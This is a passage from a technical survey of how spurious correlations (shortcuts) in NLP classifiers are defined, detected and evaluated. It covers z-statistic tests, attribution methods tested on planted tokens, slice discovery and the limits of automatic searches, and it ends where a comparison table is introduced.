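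ANLI's figures fit this pattern. Other people confirmed 62 percent of the apparent model errors in the first round, but only about 49 percent in the later rounds, which used stronger models. Some invalid examples still passed this check, since an expert who analysed 500 verified examples from each round questioned 3 to 4 percent of them.

AdaTest depends on the tester to reject invalid tests, and some testers are much better at this than others. When participants in the toxicity study wrote comments for the political side they disagreed with, reviewers from that side accepted them only about half as often as comments by its own members. The "Not sure" label in AdaTest++ helps with cases that a tester recognises as doubtful, but one participant still recorded the answer "The best band is probably Radiohead" as a failure.

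## Who decides that a correlation is a shortcut?

A tester using AdaTest decides which suggestions are valid. A fully automatic method needs a rule for this, and researchers disagree about whether any rule can work without human judgement. The simplest rule is to count every correlation between a word and a label as a shortcut.

### Counting every correlation as an artifact

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, defend this rule for tasks that require a full understanding of language. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negative review, because of negation, sarcasm or metaphor, and so doesn't judge a review by that word alone. In a dataset that tests this competence, every label should be equally common among the examples that contain a given word, so that no single word gives any information about the label. Gardner and colleagues call a task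 with this property a competency problem, and any detectable departure from it an artifact.

They accept that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, and that a developer who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use it. In their view, the word misleads only those who want to know whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. Someone therefore has to decide what a dataset is for before any statistical test can identify its artifacts.

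Their test uses a z-statistic, which measures how far a word's share of a label lies from the share expected without any correlation:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label, n is the number of occurrences, and p₀ is the expected share, which is 1/2 for two equally common labels and 1/3 for SNLI. Suppose that 60 percent of a word's occurrences in a balanced set of reviews are positive. The result depends on how often the word occurs:

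- 25 occurrences: z = 0.10 / √(0.25 / 25) = 0.10 / 0.10 = 1
- 400 occurrences: z = 0.10 / √(0.25 / 400) = 0.10 / 0.025 = 4

By chance alone, about one word in six would have a z of at least 1, and about one in 30,000 would have a z of at least 4. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so Gardner and colleagues use a stricter limit of about 5. A word that is positive 60 percent of the time would need just over 600 occurrences to reach that limit.

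Without smoothing, PMI would give a word with the same label proportions the same score at 25 occurrences as at 400. The z-statistic also depends on the count, so it picks out common words with a modest bias that PMI would rank low. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

Gardner and colleagues found that ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, responds to such words. They fine-tuned it on SNLI and gave it single words as input, leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 that had the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the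 same words in a sentence.

The number of artifacts also depends on the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues explain this with a simple model of biased writing. Suppose a word has no correlation with the label at first, but a worker throws out a fraction r of the negative examples containing it and draws new ones. The share of positive examples then rises to 1 / (2 − r). If the worker rejects one in three, the share is 60 percent. It stays there as the worker produces more examples, but z keeps growing. For the same reason, a word whose examples are positive only 51 percent of the time becomes an artifact after roughly 60,000 occurrences. This is consistent with the definition, but a large dataset will therefore yield a very long list of artifacts, most of which may hardly matter.

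Gardner and colleagues make exceptions to their own test. They applied it to the task of deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb ("We ate spaghetti with forks") or to the noun ("We ate spaghetti with meatballs"). The verb "have" followed by "of" predicted one answer almost perfectly, but they did not count this as an artifact, because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in modern English. The exception is sensible, but it comes from their knowledge of English, not from the test. They also call the choice of what counts as a simple feature "somewhat arbitrary".

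### Correlations without bias

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that words correlate with labels in almost any natural text, even when no annotator is biased. He shows this with a small grammar for sentences like "The pizza was delicious", which consist of a food, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective.

Suppose that 30 percent of the sentences praise pizza, 30 percent criticise sushi, 20 percent criticise pizza and 20 percent praise sushi. Then 60 percent of the sentences containing "pizza" are positive. If reviewers also use negation in a tenth of their positive sentences and a tenth of their negative ones, 90 percent of the sentences containing "delicious" are positive. To remove that correlation, reviewers would have to write "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". For negation to be uninformative as well, half of the positive sentences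 and half of the negative ones would have to contain it. Nobody writes like this, and a larger grammar would need many more such coincidences.

Given enough sentences, "pizza" and "delicious" both count as artifacts under the z-statistic. Eisenstein distinguishes them by asking what happens when the word is replaced. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" doesn't affect the sentiment, but changing "delicious" to "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" is also more likely to fail on new data, since reviewers may well dislike pizza but are unlikely to use "delicious" as an insult. He advises developers to focus on words that correlate with the label but could be changed without affecting it.

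Counting cannot identify those words. If exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contained a negation, neither the adjective nor the negation would correlate with the label, yet changing either one would reverse the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that spurious correlations cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge (knowledge of the task and of how language works).

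His criterion does not settle whether negation is a shortcut. NLI researchers have long treated it as a typical one, but in his grammar the label depends on both "wasn't" and "delicious", so the two words have the same status. He says that singling out negation requires an additional justification.

### Irrelevant words and insufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to treat negation separately. They describe each feature by two probabilities:

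- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the correct label would change if another word that fits the context replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that putting the feature in would produce the label.

"Spielberg" is rarely necessary or sufficient for a positive review, since adding the name doesn't make a review positive and removing it doesn't stop a review from being positive. "Not" is necessary for a contradiction in many examples but sufficient in few. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow", and the contradiction disappears without "not", but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often produces no contradiction. A model should therefore ignore "Spielberg", but it has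 to use "not" and makes a mistake only when it ignores the words that "not" combines with.

Replacing "Spielberg" with another name should never change a model's prediction, so any change is a fault. But replacing "not" often should change the prediction, so to find out whether the model relies on "not" alone, a tester has to keep the word and vary the rest of the sentence. The new words may then cause errors of their own.

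Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter for word overlap, which they also consider necessary but not sufficient. They took two models fine-tuned on MNLI and compared their accuracy on two sets of pairs with high overlap and no entailment. One set was HANS, and the other came from MNLI's development data.

| Model | HANS (%) | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2 | 93.6 |

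HANS contains passives and words like "probably" in constructions that are rare in MNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the gap. But the MNLI figures probably overstate the models' ability, because McCoy and colleagues found that about half of the MNLI training pairs with full overlap and no entailment contain a negation that models can use to guess the answer. How much the models rely on overlap is presumably somewhere between what the two columns suggest.

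The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features also affects repairs. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some MNLI hypotheses as an irrelevant feature, balanced the labels, and trained RoBERTa only on examples with "!!". The model was about equally accurate on test examples with and without it. When they repeated the experiment with word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailed ones, although overlap hadn't predicted the label in its training data. High- and low-overlap pairs require different skills. A model needs to know synonyms to see that "the whole week" entails "the entire week", but it needs to know that northern Canada is cold to see that someone there lives in a cold place. Balancing therefore doesn't make a model equally accurate with and without a necessary feature. Deleting such a feature from the model can also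 do harm. When Joshi and colleagues removed overlap from RoBERTa's internal representation, accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment, while removing "!!" made little difference.

Joshi and colleagues' two probabilities also require human judgement, because someone has to decide the correct label after each replacement, and that label depends on the context. "Not" is unnecessary for the label in the hypothesis "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", because "angrily" already contradicts the premise that she was happy. Joshi and colleagues also define a feature as spurious unless it is sufficient in every context, and admit that this could make every feature spurious, which is close to what Gardner and colleagues proposed. In practice, Joshi and colleagues suggest treating a feature as genuine if its sufficiency is high, so someone has to decide what counts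 as high.

### How far to balance a dataset

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that developers who treat every correlation as an artifact cannot remove them all by adding or deleting examples. In their example, the training set has four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get every phrase right by memorising pairs of words, but it would then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

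If developers also balanced pairs of words, each phrase would have to appear equally often with both labels, and the model could learn nothing from it. Likewise, a model could learn nothing from a dataset in which developers balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove the shortcuts but keep the useful information.

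Editing examples is a more moderate way to weaken correlations. Gardner and colleagues calculate, under assumptions they call very strong, that edits remove single-word artifacts if they change the correct label about half the time. The contrast sets from 2020 roughly fit this prediction. In a dataset of yes/no questions, edits changed the label 43 percent of the time for a typical word, and almost all the correlations became too weak to detect. Every edit to the film reviews changed the label, and the overall pattern of correlations looked much the same as before.

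Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every correlation would be desirable. Readers rely on default assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These assumptions have exceptions, but a model trained on data without the correlations would have no defaults to use when a text leaves something unsaid. This objection applies more to balanced training data than to balanced test data, which can still show whether a model relies on a default when the text contradicts it.

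A default can also mislead. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." It predicted "positive" with 99.99 percent confidence, though the writer may well have been disappointed. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model that can decline to answer or ask for more information. They defend defaults except for stereotypes, such as the association of an occupation with one gender. They say developers should try to prevent a model from learning these because of the harm they do, even where the correlation is common in real text. Deciding which correlations to exclude for this reason requires a moral judgement that no analysis of the text could replace.

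### Rules that replace the judge

A program can report every strong correlation without deciding which ones are shortcuts. Friedman and colleagues come close to this when they rank patterns by mutual information. Their results for film reviews include both actors' names and ratings such as "10/10", and 98.8 percent of the reviews with a high rating were positive. Someone sorting reviews for a website would want the model to use these ratings, but a researcher testing whether the model understands the prose would delete them.

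Other methods use a rule to sort the correlations. Wang and colleagues treat a word as a likely shortcut if it matters in one dataset but not in another. Suppose a developer compares film reviews with reviews of television series. Spielberg has produced series as well as films, and if critics praise both, his name will matter in both datasets, so the comparison will classify "Spielberg" as genuine. The replacement step can't correct this mistake, because it only removes words from the list of likely shortcuts. If the developer had used restaurant reviews as the second dataset, the name would have stayed on the list. To choose the second dataset well, the developer has to guess which correlations it shares with the first. Wang and colleagues had crowd workers make the final judgment, and they warn that such judgments can be subjective and depend on context.

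Haraguchi and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with a test of whether a rule that works in distribution goes with worse results on out-of-distribution data. Suppose someone applies this test to a model trained on film reviews, using messages to an airline as the out-of-distribution data. If "brilliant" appears mostly in sarcastic remarks like "Brilliant, my flight is late again", the model will do much worse on messages with the word than on the rest, and "brilliant → positive" will count as a shortcut. This is correct by Geirhos and colleagues' definition. But "brilliant" is real evidence that a film review is positive, and a developer who masked it would make the model worse at classifying film reviews without helping it recognize sarcasm. The word would probably have passed the test if the comparison data had been hotel reviews.

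People also choose the thresholds. Haraguchi and colleagues required a drop of more than 5 points in the F1 score. A limit of 7 would have excluded both NLI rules they present as new discoveries, "soon" (6.5 points) and "is always" (5.2), but kept "Excellent" (7.2) in sentiment analysis. Their method is less subjective because anyone can repeat it with the same settings and get the same verdict, but somebody still has to justify those settings.

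*UNMASK* instructs GPT-4o to propose patterns that recur in the data but are "not logically necessary" for the task. Read literally, this instruction allows the word "Superb" even when it is the whole review, and so the only evidence of the reviewer's opinion, because a positive review doesn't have to contain that word. This may be why the program's final lists for film reviews consisted of opinion words, none of which the later editing test confirmed. *UNMASK* contrasts such words with overlap and negation, which it describes as logically independent of whether one sentence entails another. Joshi and colleagues would dispute this for negation, since removing "not" can change whether one sentence contradicts another.

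A later filter in *UNMASK* reflects another choice. It discards any pattern that appears in more than a set share of the examples with a given label, on the assumption that the pattern is part of the label's definition. Suppose a website automatically adds "Verified fan" to all its positive reviews and to few of the others. The phrase would be a nearly perfect shortcut, and the filter would remove it before anyone tested the model.

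### Expected answers in written tests

People who write tests make a similar choice when they write down an expected answer. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an invariance test as one that changes a property "that an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label. CheckList's tests that swap names or places rely on such beliefs. Eisenstein regards such tests as partial causal models. The tester only has to claim, for instance, that the sentiment of a film review doesn't depend on who acted in the film, not explain how language works in general.

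An invariance test can be wrong for a particular sentence. Joshi and colleagues mention the review "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". If a test replaces "Titanic" with the title of a notorious flop, the review's meaning changes and a good model should change its prediction, but the test would record that change as a failure. A template that inserts film titles into hundreds of such sentences would repeat the mistake across them.

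Tests with fixed labels also involve choices. In CheckList, the correct label for "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive. This suits a company that wants to know how its customers feel today, but a company looking for past service failures might prefer "mixed". The labels in HANS are less open to dispute, because they follow from grammar and three linguists agreed with nearly all of them. However, its designers also chose how to interpret models' errors. They attribute the errors to three particular rules, but the comparison with MNLI suggests that unfamiliar constructions may cause some of these errors.

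These choices are easier to check in a written test than in an automatic search. A written test lists the expected answer beside each sentence, and a reader who disagrees can delete that test and keep the others. In a search, one choice of dataset, threshold or prompt affects the verdict on every word, and the final list doesn't show which verdicts would have changed under a different choice. But developers can easily rerun a search with other settings. If Wang and colleagues had compared film reviews with restaurant, hotel and book reviews in turn, they could have seen which words were on the list because of a single comparison, though they would still have classed a shortcut present in all four datasets as genuine.

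## What each approach misses and what it reports wrongly

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in an ordinary sentiment or NLI model, so researchers can't count how many a method misses. But they can plant a shortcut in the training data, check that the model has learned it, and see whether the method finds it.

### Planting shortcuts in text

Many automatic searches begin with an attribution method, and these methods can contradict each other. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four attribution methods to score the words in a film-review sentence for one BERT classifier. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model reacts to actors' names could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

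To find out which methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts made of invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data. Call these tokens A, B and C. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: A means one label and B means the other.
- Token in context: A and B have these meanings only if C is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: A before B means one label, and B before A means the other.

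Numerical ratings are a natural example of why context and order matter. The phrase "3 out of 10" shows that a review is negative, which "3" alone doesn't. Earlier studies found that when a review contains such a rating, BERT classifiers trained on IMDb reviews make little use of the rest of the text.

To plant an ordered pair, the program picks a text from the original data, chooses an order at random and inserts the two tokens in that order. It then gives the text the label assigned to that order, even if the label contradicts the text. These examples make the dataset 20 percent larger. The program also inserts only one of the two tokens into some of the original texts, without changing their labels, so that neither token alone predicts the label.

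Two checks confirmed that the models used the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues built nine test sets in which every label follows the shortcut, one for each kind of shortcut in each of three datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDb) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. BERT scored at least 99.7 percent on all nine, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, scored at least 99.8 percent. The same networks trained on the original data scored 50 percent on these sets, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. On ordinary test texts, the models with planted shortcuts lost at most 0.6 points on average, a drop few developers would notice.

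### Four attribution methods and two networks

All four methods give each token a score. Let xᵢ be the vector that represents token i, and f the model's output for a label.

- The gradient ∇f with respect to xᵢ shows how much a tiny change in each number of the vector would change the output. It has hundreds of components, so a program has to reduce it to one score, for instance by taking its length (the square root of the sum of its squared components).
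- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's vector: ∇f · xᵢ.
- Integrated gradients average the gradient over many steps between a blank text and the real one, then multiply the average by the difference between the real and the blank vector.
- LIME hides random sets of tokens, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts them from which tokens are visible.

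Bastings and colleagues scored each method by precision at k, the share of the k planted tokens that are among the k highest-scoring tokens in the text. k is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. They also computed the mean rank, which is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If the planted tokens are A and B and a ranking begins with A, "dull", "plot" and B, the precision is 0.5 and the rank is 4.

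The table gives precision on SST-2. Integrated gradients used a blank text made of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
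| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient length was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input did far better on the LSTM than on BERT. A method that did well on single tokens could also do poorly on larger patterns. On the LSTM, gradient times input scored 1.00 for single tokens in IMDb reviews but 0.35 for tokens in context.

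Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's components instead of taking its length, precision for single tokens in BERT fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. Averaging lets positive and negative components cancel out, so a gradient of (3, −3), which has a length of 4.2, averages to zero. For integrated gradients, replacing mask tokens with padding tokens lowered precision for ordered pairs from 0.71 to 0.14.

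These results weaken some of the evidence for searches that use integrated gradients. Wang and colleagues used integrated gradients to check their attention-based word lists, and Haraguchi and colleagues used them to choose which words to mask first. If integrated gradients rank one word of a two-word shortcut near the bottom, Haraguchi and colleagues' program masks that word early and the prediction changes. The program then records a long string of remaining words instead of the two-word rule. It is unknown how often this happened, because Haraguchi and colleagues worked with RoBERTa, which the planted-token experiment did not cover.

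The planted shortcuts were also easier to find than real ones, because the invented tokens had no other meaning and predicted the label perfectly, whereas "Spielberg" is an ordinary name that predicts it only some of the time. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once. They advise developers to decide which type of shortcut they are worried about, plant one of that type, and use whichever method finds it. Developers still have to guess the type of shortcut this way, though not the specific word.

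### When the user doesn't know what to look for

An attribution method can only highlight a planted token in a text that contains it, and a developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is may be looking at other texts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. A model counted as flawed if adding the signal to other images made it predict that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

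The study tested three kinds of explanation. Attribution methods highlight parts of the image, concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Attribution and concept activation could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them and chose images that contained them. Neither worked well for the blur. When the user did not know the signal, none of the three reliably exposed a flawed model.

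Attribution also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored each attribution map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the hospital tag, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, gradient maps scored 0.65 for the model that used the tag and 0.56 for the model that ignored it. For dog photographs, they scored lower for the flawed model (0.71) than for the normal one (0.76). A highlighted tag was therefore almost no evidence of whether the model relied on it.

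They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew which signals might be a problem. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, flawed model | Warned, normal model | Warned, flawed model |
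|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had a warning and saw concept activation rejected the flawed model. Attribution and concept activation helped participants without a warning somewhat, lowering their rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 is neutral and unlikely to stop a company from releasing the model.

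How far this applies to text is uncertain, because all the data were images. Choosing the right example should matter less in text searches like Wang and colleagues', which add up scores over a whole dataset, including every text that contains the shortcut. A high-scoring word is also easier to interpret than a bright patch on an X-ray. The result for blur probably does apply to shortcuts such as word overlap, which are not located in any particular word. The false alarms are a good reason to test a suspicious word by changing it and observing the prediction, as several of the text methods do.

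### Evidence that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even when people can't see it. They first object to the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues had used. In a simple test, they compared the maps of flawed and normal models. The similarity score was 0.991 for maps from an ideal attribution method and 0.996 for maps of pure noise, so it could not be used to distinguish an ideal method from a useless one.

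They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal in pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 140 of these models. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60, where guessing would give 50 percent.

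On one set of pictures, the classifier recognised flawed models from their attribution maps 99 to 100 percent of the time. It was almost as accurate on pictures from an unaffected class with no planted signal, where a person would see nothing unusual. On the other set, its accuracy with attribution maps was 72 to 83 percent. Across both sets, its accuracy was 68 to 89 percent with explanations based on influential training examples and 57 to 74 percent with explanations based on concepts.

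This answers only part of the objection. The classifier was trained on 70 models with the shortcut it was meant to detect, while a developer facing an unknown shortcut has one model and no labelled examples. Cardozo and colleagues have shown that the information exists, but someone still has to find a way to extract it without already knowing the shortcut.

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) try to put such information into words for sound classifiers. They trained models on recordings in which, for example, all the applause came with laughter. Their program blanks out short segments to find those that drive a prediction, and six audio-language models describe the sounds in those segments. A language model then condenses the descriptions into a few concepts for each class, and the program keeps a concept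 if at least three of the six models support it.

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts. The program identified three of them: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. It reported the fourth, the wind behind birdsong, only as "continuous sound". The classifier for dogs had not learned to rely on the clock in its recordings, and the program correctly reported no clock. But it wrongly listed "explosion" for applause, apparently because the audio-language models had misidentified the clapping. The method is promising because it found laughter without anyone having to name it in advance, though five cases are too few to estimate how often it would miss a shortcut.

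### Methods that start from errors

A program can collect a model's mistakes and look for what they have in common, instead of identifying which inputs matter to the model. Slice discovery finds groups of similar examples in a dataset, called slices, on which the model does badly. Domino, published in 2022 for images, is one of the best-known programs of this kind. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to text with a program called Edisa and a benchmark called DEIM.

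Edisa represents each text by a vector z that summarises its content, the model's predicted probabilities p, and the error distance E. The error distance is the correct answer minus the prediction:

E = y − p

Suppose that a review is positive, which makes y equal to (1, 0), and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.2. Then E = (1, 0) − (0.2, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.8). For a correct prediction with 95 percent confidence, E would be (0.05, −0.05). The program then estimates how likely each text is to belong to slice j:

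P(j | text) ∝ P(j) × P(z | j)^γ × P(E | j)^λ₁ × P(p | j)^λ₂

The exponents control how much each kind of information counts. Texts end up in the same slice if they have similar content and the model makes a similar mistake on them. Domino works similarly but treats the labels and predictions as categories instead of continuous numbers.

Once Edisa has learned the slices from labelled texts, it can flag new, unlabelled texts that the model is likely to get wrong. Hua and colleagues tested this with three models on nine datasets. The table shows the average percentage of flagged texts that the model got wrong. The last row shows the result of flagging the texts on which the model was least confident.

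| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63.3 | 57.0 | 51.2 |
| Domino | 50.7 | 46.7 | 37.7 |
| Lowest confidence | 51.3 | 50.2 | 47.3 |

Edisa did best on average, but Domino did worse than the confidence rule on all three models. On MNLI, whose shortcuts researchers know best, Edisa had no clear advantage over the confidence rule. Edisa scored 61.1, 61.7 and 57.3 percent for the three models, and the rule scored 60.9, 62.8 and 57.3.

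DEIM explains a slice by checking 38 features, such as length, negation and mentions of gender, and reporting those significantly more common inside the slice than outside it. On a test of grammatical judgement, the slices grouped sentences such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on", which the model had wrongly accepted. People wrote the list of features, so DEIM can group unexpected errors but can only identify causes already on the list.

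Hua and colleagues also measured how well the programs group errors that share a known feature. They mixed misclassified texts that had the feature with an equal number of randomly chosen ones. On average, Edisa put 59 percent of the texts with the feature into error slices, but only 19 percent of the texts in those slices had it. For MNLI, the figures were 35 and 8 percent. The 19 and 8 percent figures are hard to reconcile with the description of the test, because about half of the texts had the feature, so a single slice containing every text would have scored about 50 percent. If the figures are right, a developer would have to read many irrelevant errors to spot the pattern.

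Just Train Twice, another method from 2021, trains a model, gives more weight to the training examples it got wrong, and trains again. This is meant to repair the model, but it doesn't show the developer what the shortcut was. In *UNMASK*'s comparison, the method lowered a BERT model's accuracy on SNLI from 80.1 to 75.4 percent when the model was trained on MNLI. The method was unusable for toxic comments because BERT's error rate of about 3 percent left too few errors for the second round of training to converge.

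### When a shortcut causes no errors

A program that clusters errors needs data on which the shortcut fails. In Chew and colleagues' experiment, every training review containing "movie" was negative. If the evaluation reviews follow the same rule, a model that relies on the word labels them all correctly, so there are no errors to cluster. The planted tokens in Bastings and colleagues' experiment would be just as hard to find, since BERT mislabeled at most three in a thousand of the texts that followed the shortcut.

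Weaker correlations leave some errors to find. If 90 of 100 reviews naming Spielberg are positive, a model that labels them all positive because of the name makes ten errors, and a program might group those errors. But the better the shortcut works on the evaluation data, the fewer errors it produces. Hua and colleagues suspect that Edisa's results were weaker on ELECTRA, the most accurate of their three models, because ELECTRA made too few errors.

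Bolaños and colleagues scored classifiers by average recall, the mean of the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the model labels correctly. Their classifier for liquids, trained on clips that also contained women's voices, scored 0.847 on test clips of the same kind. A classifier trained without the voices scored 0.829 on its own test clips, so the flawed model looked slightly better. The flawed model's score fell to 0.579 on clips without voices.

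Benchmarks for slice discovery usually supply the errors that a program has to find. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes dcbench, a collection of 886 image tests, some of which involve a spurious correlation. In each test, the benchmark's designers have already marked a group of validation images on which the model does badly. The paper's own program found these groups more precisely than Domino did. This shows that it is better at grouping failures that are present in the data, but a developer whose data contain no such failures would first have to obtain some. A hand-written test such as HANS could supply them, but whoever wrote the test would already have guessed the shortcut.

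### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is only a set of examples, so someone has to work out what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusion. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and another program, PlaneSpot, on its results. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 photographs and described a group on which they thought the model did badly. As a baseline, some sets were random samples of the model's errors.

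Johnson and colleagues found enough new matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on its photographs was at least 20 points lower than on that kind of object in general. The descriptions were correct 73 percent of the time for Domino, 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 35 percent for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

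Participants could not tell whether a slice was reliable by how well its photographs fitted together. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a participant's description, the description was correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all slices from the two programs. This can happen because of how the programs select photographs. Suppose a model detects broccoli in 70 percent of all photographs that contain it, and in 70 of 100 photographs of broccoli on pizza. A program that looks for errors may show 20 of the 30 failures on pizza. All 20 fit the description "broccoli on pizza", but the model does no worse on pizza than elsewhere.

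The participants also disagreed with each other. Three people saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. They gave three different descriptions for 30 percent. A slice is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses, as *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends. The paper's program helps test those hypotheses by collecting all the examples that fit a given description, including those the model gets right. A tester could use templates for the same purpose.

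These results come from photographs, and text may be easier or harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues' annotators judged single words, which is simpler than finding what 20 texts have in common.

### What rediscovering a known shortcut proves

No complete list of shortcuts exists, so developers of search programs often point out that their program found the ones already known. *UNMASK* recovered word overlap and negation in MNLI, which earlier researchers had identified by hand. Its developers chose BERT and RoBERTa partly because an earlier study had established which shortcuts each model uses. This check is useful because a search that missed such strong patterns would not be worth using. It also shows that the later filters keep these patterns.

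Recovering known shortcuts is weak evidence that the search can find unknown ones. GPT-4o proposed the patterns, and its training data probably included discussions of HANS, annotation artifacts and the word "not", because researchers had published on them for years before its release. It could have recalled overlap and negation from training instead of detecting them in the examples. This is an inference from the dates and from how widely known these shortcuts are, not an experimental result. *UNMASK* hides the labels from GPT-4o, which prevents it from matching patterns to labels but does not remove what it learned in training. The same doubt applies to its recovery of six of eight identity groups in toxic comments, because bias against such groups is a standard topic in research on toxicity filters.

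Searches that don't use a language model to propose patterns are less open to this objection. Friedman and colleagues used a grammar rather than a model trained on earlier papers, so their search could only have found "man" paired with "woman" in the data. Their own knowledge may still have influenced the design, since knowing that NLI shortcuts involve both sentences is a reason to choose a grammar that covers both.

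A simple control would be to ask the language model for likely shortcuts in NLI without showing it any examples. If it lists overlap and negation, then finding them in MNLI is weak evidence that it can discover patterns in data. In a better experiment, researchers would plant shortcuts that no publication describes. A program could choose them at random from a large set of possible rules, such as "the premise has exactly two commas" or "the hypothesis mentions a colour that the premise doesn't", and hide the choice from the people running the search. Before the search, the researchers would use Bastings and colleagues' two checks to confirm that the model under test had learned each rule.

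Such an experiment should also include patterns that correlate with a label but that the model has not learned, like the clock in the dog recordings. The share of learned shortcuts that the search reports would measure its coverage, and the number of unlearned patterns it reports would measure its false alarms. Human testers could work on the same model for the same number of hours, to allow a direct comparison of the two approaches. Planted rules might still be easier to find than natural ones, so the experimenters would need to vary how often each rule occurs and how well it predicts the label.

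### Which methods cover which shortcuts

The table compares the methods by type of shortcut. "Found" means at least one study detected a pattern or failure of that type. "Missed" means the method overlooked a known case or has no way to represent one, and "untested" means the main studies of the method did not test for that type. For hand-written tests, "found" also means someone had already suspected the problem.

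In the table, word searches include attribution methods, which found the planted two-token shortcuts when the method suited the network. Searches based on words, grammar or code sometimes detect a topic through its typical words, but they miss a style such as sarcasm that has no fixed vocabulary. AdaTest's entry for topics refers to the classifier that had learned to label nearly everything about immigration as neutral. Most entries for error clustering are untested because DEIM measured whether similar errors were grouped together, not whether a shortcut had caused them. The last row covers abilities that the data never require, such as recognising that a customer's opinion has changed. A search of the data cannot find such a gap because there are no examples to count or errors to cluster.

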